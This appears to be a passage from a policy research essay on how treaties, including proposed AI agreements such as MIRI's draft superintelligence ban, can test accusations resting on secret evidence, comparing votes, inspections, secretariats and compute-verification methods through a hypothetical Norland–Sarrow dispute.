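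| Unclassified summary | Nobody new | The substance of the charge | Those that the accused can disprove |
| Cleared panel or special advocate | The panel, and a lawyer acting for the accused | Usually a summary | Forgeries and contradictions in the file |
| Using the secret only to choose a site | Nobody, or a few staff | An inspection | Claims about things that would leave traces |

If Norland shares its recording with the OPCW's staff in confidence, they can listen to all of it and compare it with Sarrow's declarations and import records. But they will hear only what Norland chooses to hand over. If Norland recorded 40 calls and the manager talked about flame retardant in 39 of them, it could hand over only the one in which he didn't. The staff can reduce this risk by asking for everything from the same source and treating a refusal as a reason to doubt the accusation.

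A summary of secret evidence is easier to test the more detail it gives. Suppose Norland accuses Sarrow of having a chemical weapons programme. If the summary says only that the programme exists, Sarrow has nothing specific to answer. If it says that a lorry took 40 drums out of the east gate on the night of 3 May, Sarrow can produce its gate records, and other governments can check their own satellite pictures. A government that is lying will prefer the vague version, but so will an honest one if the details could expose its source.

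Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, at first in deportation cases based on secret evidence. These security-cleared lawyers read the closed file and argue for the person in a closed hearing. After reading the file, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, so they cannot ask about an alibi. If an advocate for Sarrow read in Norland's file that Sarrow's plant manager was at a meeting in Vienna, the advocate couldn't ask Sarrow where he was that day, because the question would reveal what Norland knows.

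In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a detained person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. General assertions were not enough if the case against the person rested mainly on the closed file.

Neither the CWC nor the CTBT provides for a special advocate, and appointing one for a state would be awkward because Norland wouldn't show its intercepts to a citizen of Sarrow, and Sarrow would distrust anyone Norland had cleared. The two sides would more easily agree on a standing panel, chosen before any dispute from countries they both accept, than on an advocate chosen during one.

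The last remedy is an inspection, which avoids the argument about the evidence. Norland tells the staff which building to visit, and the case then depends on what inspectors find there. To protect the source, the staff could visit five buildings, including the one Norland named, so that Sarrow couldn't tell which one had prompted the visit. That would cost more, and inspectors would also see inside four buildings that nobody suspects.

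A state making a pretextual accusation may welcome this arrangement, because it wants the visit. If Norland invents a phone call to get inspectors near the submarines, finding the plant empty will cast doubt on the accusation only after Norland's observer has been past the fence. Tips should therefore go to inspectors who, like the IAEA's, work without an observer from the accusing state.

### What is the accused entitled to?

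The fullest legal answer comes from the sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze on his assets because he had no chance to answer the case against him.

The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept the freeze in place. He sued again. In its second judgment, in July 2013, the Court set out how judges should handle secret evidence. The authority must give the person reasons specific enough to answer, and if he disputes them, it must substantiate at least one that can support the sanction. It may show the judges material that it can't show him. The judges decide whether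 secrecy is necessary, consider whether he could have a summary instead, and take into account that he couldn't challenge what he hadn't seen.

If the authority won't show the material even to the judges, they must decide the case without it. That is roughly how Kadi won. The Court found one of the reasons given against him too vague, and it had received no evidence to rebut his detailed denials of the others. The Court held this lack of evidence against the accusers, but that doesn't prove the accusation was false, because some government may have had evidence that it never gave the EU.

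By then the UN had already removed him from its list, after a review by its Ombudsperson. The Security Council created this office in 2009, partly because of cases like Kadi's. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the case to the listed person, and assesses whether the information provides a "reasonable and credible basis" for keeping the name on the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the listing or one of them refers the question to the full Council.

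The Ombudsperson can see secret evidence only if the government that holds it agrees. More than a dozen governments have made arrangements to share it. The voting rule gives the others a reason to cooperate, because if a government shows the Ombudsperson nothing, the name may come off the list. Russia or the United States could still force a vote in the Security Council and veto the removal.

As a government with diplomats and an army, Sarrow has a weaker claim to these protections than a man whose bank accounts are frozen. A chemical inspection is also much shorter, lasting three and a half days, whereas Kadi's assets stayed frozen for more than a decade. It would be reasonable to let Norland's secret evidence start an inspection if the staff find it credible, but to refuse to base a finding of non-compliance on anything Sarrow has had no chance to answer. Sudan has so far had the opposite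 treatment. The United States imposed sanctions based on evidence that Sudan says it was never given, and no inspection has taken place.

### Which remedies catch a fabrication?

Forged documents are the easiest kind of fabricated evidence to detect, as long as a competent outsider sees the originals. A secretariat or a panel with security clearance could expose them, as the IAEA exposed the Niger papers, but a public summary or an inspection would not reveal a forged signature.

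An informer's invented story is much harder to test. A panel can look for contradictions, but a careful liar won't leave many. Reading Curveball's file more closely might have raised doubts, and some intelligence officers had them, but the inspectors who went to the site found a wall that contradicted his account. When the accusation concerns something physical and lasting, the best test of an informer is to inspect the site he names, particularly if he has described it in detail. Inspection works badly for a chemical like chlorine, which leaves little behind.

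A laboratory can vouch for a physical sample only from the moment someone reliable took charge of it. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators collected grenade shells and soil from a border post and gave them to an OPCW team. The team confirmed that the chain of custody was unbroken, and two separate laboratories found CS, a riot-control gas that the CWC bans in war. These checks would expose tampering with the shells in transit but would be less useful for detecting gas planted before the samples were collected, so the team also took statements from witnesses.

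In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that the toxin epibatidine had poisoned Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. They said they had analysed samples from his body. Because they named the toxin, another laboratory could check their result if they handed over what remained of the samples, but it could not check how the samples got out of Russia, which is presumably what the governments most want to keep secret.

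None of these remedies shows whether the accuser or its source invented the evidence. If the inspectors find a wall where Norland's informer described a road, Norland may have lied or the informer may have fooled it. To tell which, a council would need to know what Norland had in its file on the day it made the accusation. A treaty could require every accuser to deposit a sealed copy of its file with the secretariat when it makes the accusation. A security-cleared panel would open the copy only if the inspection found nothing and the accused alleged abuse. An honest government would risk exposing some of its secrets, and a careful liar could forge a file in advance. But the minister with the anonymous post would have no real evidence to deposit, and nobody could add to or alter the file afterwards.

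## What checks do draft AI agreements contain?

Governments have not yet had to choose among these checks for AI, because none of the main diplomatic initiatives of late 2026 gives one state a formal way to accuse another. Researchers have written the most detailed clauses on accusation, inspection and force, but those clauses do little to restrain a dishonest accuser.

### What have governments signed?

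On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Britain, Japan and Canada among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States and China did not sign. Developers promised to disclose known risks, build ways to shut down their models, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

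The declaration's closest equivalent to an accusation procedure is a passage on sharing warnings. The signatories "recognize the value" of telling one another promptly about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. A government could use such a channel to warn that a laboratory abroad had lost control of a model, but the other country would have no duty to answer, and nobody would check the warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

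Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

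Britain wants the G20, which it will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

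All three initiatives mainly concern how safely companies build AI. The experts in the British proposal would check developers, but the proposal includes no way to check whether a government has complied. If Norland believed that Sarrow's government was hiding an AI project, it would have fewer options than under the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least lets a suspicious state call a meeting.

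### A draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Its draft treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the other version that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

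Both drafts ban training runs (the computations that create or improve a model) that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. Both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable.

Suppose Sarrow closes its pesticide plant and Norland believes the building is now full of undeclared AI chips. Under Article XI of either draft, Norland notifies Sarrow, the Executive Council and the Director-General. Sarrow has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the CWC allows for clarification. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, Norland can request a challenge inspection.

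| | Version published with the book | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Vote needed to inspect | Majority | Consensus |
| Can an accused Council member vote? | Yes | Yes, and it can veto |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Limit on inspections | 20 a year in each country | 20 a year in each country |
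| Inspectors | Agency officials whom both sides accept | Inspectors whom both sides accept |
| Penalty for an abusive request | None | None |

Neither draft lists what a request must contain. An inspection requires "credible information", which neither draft defines.

### Where would the intelligence go?

Both drafts create an Information Consolidation division to collect intelligence from governments' own spies and satellites. The division would protect secrets and could accept anonymous reports. Its analysis can lead the Council to consider an inspection that no government has requested. A government could therefore accuse another anonymously, whether in good faith or not. The OPCW's rules largely prevent anonymous accusations.

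The drafts allow more kinds of evidence than the CTBT, under which an inspection request must rest on sensor readings or other technical data. Information from an insider could be enough to start an AI inspection. The drafts offer whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation if they provide credible information "in good faith", but set no such condition for governments.

The November paper adds a clause that could discourage other countries from sharing secrets. Its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If another country had a source inside a Chinese laboratory and reported what the source had seen, China would get the report. The paper also requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it does not specify which rule prevails when the whistleblower is Chinese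 or American.

Scher and colleagues recognise that intelligence agencies will share information only if the risk to their methods is very small. In their commentary, they cite the common rule that nobody may pass on shared intelligence without the originating agency's permission, but the clause in the treaty text requires nearly the opposite.

### Access, searches and the choice of inspectors

Sarrow must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, whereas the CWC allows a state about five days. A day is too short to move thousands of chips unnoticed. But both drafts give three eight-chip servers as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring, and those would fit in a van. Engineers could also erase the records of a training run in minutes. Inspectors would then find the chips but not know how they had been used, although an undeclared cluster of that size would already be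 a violation.

During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search any person or vehicle leaving it, whereas CWC inspectors may not search private cars. This makes it harder to smuggle out a server, but the drafts let officials "from a Party" carry out the searches and do not exclude those from the accusing Party. Norland's naval officers could search the bags of submarine engineers leaving Sarrow's site, which might be more useful to a spy than the observer role that the CWC offers.

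Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. This protects Sarrow from a team made up of Norland's friends, but Sarrow could also reject one name after another until the 24 hours ran out. The drafts try to prevent this delay by having the agency keep lists of approved inspectors in advance, but they have no rule for what happens if the two sides still can't agree. Under the CWC, the Director-General chooses the team.

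The drafts have no equivalent of the CWC's detailed rules on managed access. They require inspectors to take "absolute care" of sensitive information and to pass on only information relevant to the treaty, but they don't expressly give Sarrow the right to cover a submarine during an inspection.

A country could be inspected at most 20 times a year, however many governments accuse it. This limit would prevent a campaign of endless inspections, which the CWC does not rule out. But 20 is a lot given that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the CWC, and the limit is the same whether a country has two data centres or hundreds.

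A violator could also try to use up its own inspection quota. Sarrow's allies could request 20 inspections of harmless buildings early in the year, leaving none for the pesticide plant. Under the book's version, they would need a Council majority, and a majority could also raise the limit afterwards. Under the November paper, raising the limit takes consensus, so China could block an increase in the limit on inspections of China.

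### Why can the accused veto an inspection?

The book's version requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which probably means eight of the 15 members. It doesn't exclude the accuser or the accused from the vote, but excluding them would hardly change the result. If both sit on the Council, Norland has its own vote and needs seven of the other 13. If both had to stand aside, it would still need seven of those 13.

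The omission matters far more in the November paper, where the Council begins with two members and every inspection needs consensus. Neither Article III nor Article X makes an accused member stand aside, so China and the United States can each veto an inspection at home or in an allied country. The Council would presumably also need consensus to find non-compliance, so an accused member could block that finding too.

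Without neutral members, a council of the United States and China must either give the accused a veto or let the accuser decide alone. If the accused could not vote, the United States could send inspectors into China on its own vote, whatever its motives, and China could do the same to the United States. If the accuser could not vote either, nobody would be left to decide.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on other grounds. They argue that any AI agreement depends on these two countries and is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve changes. The Council can expand, but each new member would get a veto.

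The veto would do less damage at declared sites, because on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve larger permitted training runs in writing. They wouldn't need an accusation to be there. Challenge inspections matter most at undeclared sites, where a cheating government would also have the strongest reason to use its veto.

Other countries would have much less protection. Sarrow has no seat on this Council, so if the United States and China both wanted to inspect its plant, it could not vote against the inspection. An honest accusation by Sarrow against either country would fail unless the accused country consented.

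Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the CWC's and quote the passage that gives every member the right to request one. But they reverse the CWC's voting rule so that a single objection can stop an inspection, and they don't explain why.

### No penalty for a bad request

Neither draft penalizes abusive requests in its clauses on inspections and disputes. No rule forbids members from making unfounded accusations, and if inspectors find nothing, the Council does not have to consider whether the accuser acted in bad faith. Norland would not risk having to pay for the inspection.

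The drafts provide for punishing other abuses. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity counts as a violation, and a state can complain that another has misused force under the treaty. The Council can respond to a violation with extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware. It might also treat a malicious inspection request as a violation, but it would first have to identify a duty that the accuser had broken.

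This leaves the vote and the annual limit as the main defences against pretexts. They might be enough if governments rarely made false accusations. By not including a penalty, the drafts also avoid the risk of deterring honest accusers, although the commentary on these clauses does not give that as a reason.

### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of both drafts allows "Protective Actions" to stop someone from building superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. A member may act against another member or against a country that never joined, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is engaged in prohibited development or about to begin it.

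The government taking action decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. It needs no vote beforehand and does not have to show the evidence to the Council or the technical body. Force is supposed to be a last resort, and except in an emergency a state must first try other measures. The drafts give trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as examples, but not inspections.

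Under the November paper, the United States would need China's agreement to send inspectors to a suspected Chinese data centre, but it would not need anyone's agreement to attack the site.

The accuser also does not have to prove that a developer was trying to build superintelligence, because under Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to have that aim. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. A secret training run of that size would count as an attempt to build superintelligence even if the developers only wanted a better chatbot. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

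Each draft forbids using these actions "as a pretext" for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. Norland would break this rule if it bombed the supposed data centre to sink the submarines next door. The list omits what may be the most likely ulterior motive, crippling a competitor's AI industry. The general rule that actions must be "strictly limited" to preventing superintelligence would cover it, but an attack with that motive would look the same as an honest one.

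The attacking state must publish a statement when the attack begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's purpose, identify the targeted activities and equipment, and say when the attack will stop, but it doesn't have to include any evidence. Norland could comply by announcing that it had destroyed an illegal data centre and would stop once the chips were gone. This is still more than a government has to publish now, and naming a particular building would give outsiders something to check.

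The Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the same measures it uses for other violations. Under the book's version, a majority could presumably make that finding, and the Council would report to all the members. Under the November paper, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Neither draft guarantees inspectors access to the wreckage, although counting destroyed chips might be the best way to test the accuser's claim.

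Members, including the target of an attack, promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. An innocent country would have to decide whether this promise applied, based on the treaty's conditions, before anyone had reviewed the attack.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. In their view, writing the rules down makes the threat clearer to a would-be violator and lets the treaty include limits on misuse. They hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. States do bomb suspected weapons sites without any treaty clause permitting it, but a clause that permits it would give a dishonest accuser a legal argument it doesn't have today.

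That argument would have limits, because the UN Charter overrides its members' other treaties and a country outside the agreement has not consented to it. The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran did not establish that it had a weapons programme, so the example shows how easily a government can treat evidence of one violation as proof of a worse one.

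### What do other proposals add?

Some researchers concentrate on producing better evidence, which would leave less to argue about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large AI projects. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

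The paper lists one disadvantage of national intelligence as being "harder for third parties to verify". Readings from a device that both governments have examined would be much easier to trust than Norland's phone intercept. However, nobody has yet built or fully tested many of these technologies, and the paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

Baker and colleagues are also more cautious about enforcement than the MIRI drafts. Where the same tool can both monitor chips and shut them down, they suggest that several parties should have to approve its use for enforcement, which would stop a lone accuser from switching off a rival's data centre. But they suggest that a treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. If Sarrow turned inspectors away to protect its submarines, such a treaty would presume it was hiding AI chips.

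Accusations about research are harder to check. The workshop paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) cites work finding that around half of the technical advances used in two well-known AI models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small, so an accusation of secret research would often depend on an informer or an intercepted message.

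Scher lists 28 possible checks. One is an international warrant to search buildings, files and computers, which could require approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's agreement. The judge could read secret evidence before any search and would be under no obligation to side with the accuser. However, the description sets no standard of evidence for the warrants, and a government that wanted to avoid searches could refuse to agree on a judge.

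Another option is to have an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only apparent violations, so that human inspectors never see the rest of the code. This would work roughly like managed access at a chemical plant. Scher warns that someone could trick the AI, and that inspectors would have to make sure the laboratory had shown it all the relevant code.

### Who has inspected in past treaties?

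In *Who Watches?*, a paper from a two-day research event in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements. They used an Uppsala University database that helps to answer the old question of whether countries should inspect each other or leave inspections to an international body.

In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 arrangements (95%). In agreements with more members, states inspected each other under 53% of the 38 arrangements, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections under 26%, and an existing outside organisation did so under 21%. International bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection arrangements.

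These figures count arrangements, so a treaty with many inspection clauses weighs more than a treaty with one. They also record what the treaties provide for, which is not always what happened. And because 13 is a small number, a few treaties could account for most of the pattern.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same database in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and also report 99 arrangements, but from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. The main percentages agree despite this small discrepancy. They also report that all ten clauses forbidding interference with other states' satellites and sensors come from two-party treaties. That count may depend on how the clauses were coded, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the CTBT, which is open to every country.

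The MIRI drafts follow both traditions. The book's version relies on an international agency's staff, as many larger treaties do. The November paper aims for worldwide membership but gives the United States and China many of the powers that rivals have had over each other in two-party treaties. Both models are common in the historical database, but it can't show which is better at stopping false accusations because it does not record whether an accusation was honest.

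Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that some inspections start automatically, without an accusation, when a monitoring network detects unusual patterns in data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector. That can't be the whole explanation, since no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection of any country, with or without a protector.

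An automatic trigger would start inspections without an ulterior motive and with less stigma than a rival's accusation. But governments would still argue over where to set it. A low threshold might bring inspectors to Sarrow over a new aluminium smelter, while a secret data centre could stay just below a high one. The trigger would also miss a few researchers with eight chips, so somebody would still have to make the accusation in that case.

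## Which checks would suit an AI agreement whose accusers hold secret evidence?

If Norland accuses Sarrow of training a forbidden AI model, the other members of their treaty may have only days to decide whether to believe a government that won't show its evidence. Such accusations are harder to judge than those about chemical or nuclear weapons because a violation can be over quickly and few governments could detect it. The suspected building probably does lawful work too, and its secrets are worth far more than a chemical plant's formula for flame retardant.

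### How fast can a state break the limit?

The MIRI drafts ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. At 40% of that speed, which is plausible for a well-run cluster, 10,000 of these chips would perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours. That is less than the 96 hours the CTBT gives its council just to vote on an inspection.

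The run could be even faster. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues put the same chip's full speed at 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which it can reach in a less precise format. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 35 hours.

A higher limit gives a council much more time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them ban training above a set size, which is 10<sup>24</sup> operations in one, 10<sup>25</sup> in another and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two. At the slower speed, runs of those sizes would take this long:

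| H100 chips | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 69 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 69 hours | 9½ months |

Under the highest limit, even the slowest procedures in the chemical and nuclear treaties would be fast enough. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits will have to fall as better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, so councils would have less and less time.

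The easiest clusters to hide are also the slowest. A hall of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building that size. One program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A hall of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, but it would need a month to reach even the lowest limit. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

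Speed matters so much because a training run produces a file. Inspectors who reach a chemical plant late may still find a stock of nerve agent to destroy, but engineers can copy a finished model and hide the copies anywhere. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, makes this point in *Proving the Negative*, an article about a possible US-China agreement. He writes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning" (Daley, 2026).

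### Who could find out, and what else would inspectors see?

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that watching from outside cannot alone verify compliance with rules on AI development, because the same hardware can run almost any computation. Public records mostly help identify who owns the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%.

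A government would need an informer or access to the other side's communications to learn that a particular data hall began an undeclared run on Monday. Presumably only a few governments could manage this against a well-guarded laboratory, though nobody seems to have counted them. If so, most members of a broad treaty would have no evidence of their own to compare with the accuser's.

The suspected building is also unlikely to be used only for forbidden work. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they connect and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which buildings are used for national security work. Harack and colleagues add that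 armed forces won't want a rival to know where all their chips are, because an attacker could use that information.

### One intercept, four procedures

Suppose Norland and Sarrow have joined a treaty with the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. At noon on a Monday, Norland announces that Sarrow has just begun an undeclared run on 10,000 H100s in Hall 7 of a data centre. Norland says it intercepted a call between two engineers, and that releasing the recording would show Sarrow where the tap is.

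If the accusation is true, the run will finish at about nine on Thursday morning. If it was invented, there was no call, Hall 7 is running a permitted model that helps design submarine hulls, and Norland's navy would like to see the designs.

If the blocking vote follows the CWC's timetable, the Council has until midnight on Monday to stop the inspection. It can't examine the recording, so it is unlikely to find 31 members willing to call the request frivolous or abusive, and the inspection will probably go ahead whether the accusation is true or invented. But Sarrow can keep the inspectors out of the hall until noon on Saturday. By then the real run will have been over for two days, and if the accusation was invented, the inspectors will find the hull designs. Adopting the 24-hour access rule in the MIRI drafts would help more than changing the vote, because it could get inspectors inside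 by midnight on Tuesday, when the run is about half done.

With an approval vote on the CTBT's timetable, the council may not decide until noon on Friday, more than a day after the run ends. Norland needs 30 votes. It can describe the call in enough detail to persuade council members, which may expose the tap, or it can ask them to trust it. Governments with no intelligence of their own would probably vote with their friends. If Norland is unpopular, this protects Sarrow whether the charge is invented or true.

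If Norland and Sarrow are the only two council members and must agree, Sarrow refuses both times, once to hide the run and once to hide the hulls, so Norland learns very little from a refusal. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attackers, so a government can obstruct an inspection for reasons unrelated to banned weapons.

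No existing treaty lets a secretariat hear secret evidence and then order an inspection on its own authority. Suppose an AI agreement does, and a member state, Norland, brings the secretariat a recording of a tapped phone call between engineers. The staff have 12 hours to decide whether to inspect. Software can now imitate a voice, so the recording alone would prove little. The staff could ask Norland for the raw signal and for other calls from the same tap, then check the engineers' names and the time of the call against the treaty's records. But Norland could still withhold calls that don't fit its story, and a powerful member could threaten the head of the secretariat, as José Bustani said happened to him at the OPCW.

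| Procedure | Inspectors enter Hall 7 | The real run by then | Secrets exposed | Who can obstruct | An invented charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking vote | Saturday noon | Finished | Sarrow's | 31 of 41 council members, or Sarrow by delay | Gets its inspection |
| Approval vote | After Friday noon | Finished | Possibly Norland's source, then Sarrow's | 22 of 51 council members | Fails unless Norland has 30 friends |
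| Consensus of two rivals | Never, if Sarrow objects | Finished | None | Sarrow alone | Fails |
| Secretariat that has heard the recording, with 24-hour access | Midnight on Tuesday | Half done | Norland's source to a few staff, then Sarrow's | Norland by withholding calls, or Sarrow at the gate | Depends on the forgery |

Of the four checks, the secretariat works best against a real training run. It is also the only one that judges the evidence itself, but a good forgery would fool it.

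### How could Sarrow answer without opening the hall?

Everyone argues about the recording because Sarrow has no believable way to show what Hall 7 was doing. A MIRI working paper proposes one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. If someone changes the data, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can practically work backwards from a hash to the data. The system would work like this:

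1. Devices on the data centre's cables calculate hashes of the traffic going in and out of the AI servers.
2. The devices send the hashes to both Sarrow and the foreign verifier. Sarrow recalculates them to make sure that nothing else is leaking out.
3. Sarrow keeps the data itself, along with a log of what it says the servers were doing.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and Sarrow must feed the matching data into sealed computers inside its own building.
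5. Each side has its own computer there, which repeats the recorded work and checks it against the log. No result leaves until the two computers agree.

By default, the verifier learns little more than whether the sample passed. Sarrow fails the test if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash.

With such a system in place, Norland would only need to name a place and a period, and it could widen the period to protect its source. If it accused Sarrow of a run sometime in the past month, about one record in ten would come from the 69 hours of the real run, and 30 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those records. If it named a whole year, about 380 samples would be needed for the same chance. This assumes that the records are complete and that the sealed computers always detect a bad sample.

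If the accusation is invented, the samples match the log and nobody sees a submarine. Norland can keep saying it has a recording, but other governments would have better evidence than a recording they haven't heard.

The verifier can also add up the chip-hours that a data centre has not explained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre showing that these hours are too few for a violation. The run in Hall 7 would take about 694,000 chip-hours, and the hall supplies 240,000 a day. If checked work accounts for 95% of that time, 12,000 chip-hours a day remain, and the run would take about 58 days.

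Scher and Thiergart see promise in a simpler method for buildings that only serve finished models to users. Engineers would give a group of, for example, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the model's text but not the much heavier traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

### What has anyone demonstrated?

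Parts of this already work between organisations that are not enemies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one of them without revealing the data. Such demonstrations depend on hardware that keeps a computation secret, like recent Nvidia chips with confidential computing features. Harack thinks those features are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns that they were not designed to withstand attacks by a great power.

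Nobody has built Cankaya's full system, and the paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes. Each side would bring its own computer because, Cankaya writes, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related way to record a cluster's traffic, but this method produces raw evidence that somebody must still check for compliance.

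Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. Sarrow could use one to prove mathematically, without revealing the model or the data, that a computation followed stated rules. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for the run in Hall 7, the proof would take about eight years on similar hardware. This is a crude extrapolation from a much smaller task, but it shows that the method would have to become much faster to be practical.

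*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that requires less computation. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to one model, then proves that this model reaches a claimed score on chosen text. According to Xia and colleagues, the computation required does not depend on how long the training took, and one such audit of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Sarrow could use this to prove the score of a model it had declared, but it might also have an undeclared model. None of the systems that Xia and colleagues list can prove that a training run did not happen.

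Better proofs alone would not solve this, because they cover only the computers Sarrow has declared. Harack and colleagues point out that it is far easier to show what a known team did than to show that no other team exists. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, enough for a hundred halls like Hall 7.

Records could therefore show that Hall 7 complied, but not that all of Sarrow did. A dishonest accuser would probably learn to allege a secret hall somewhere in the mountains. A treaty can limit this by requiring the accuser to name a location. Inspectors at an undeclared site could start by counting the chips, which reveals much less than finding out what the chips compute. If Norland names an empty cave, the visit burdens Sarrow very little.

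Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but such access brings back the risk that inspectors will see the hull designs.

### When the monitoring system makes the accusation

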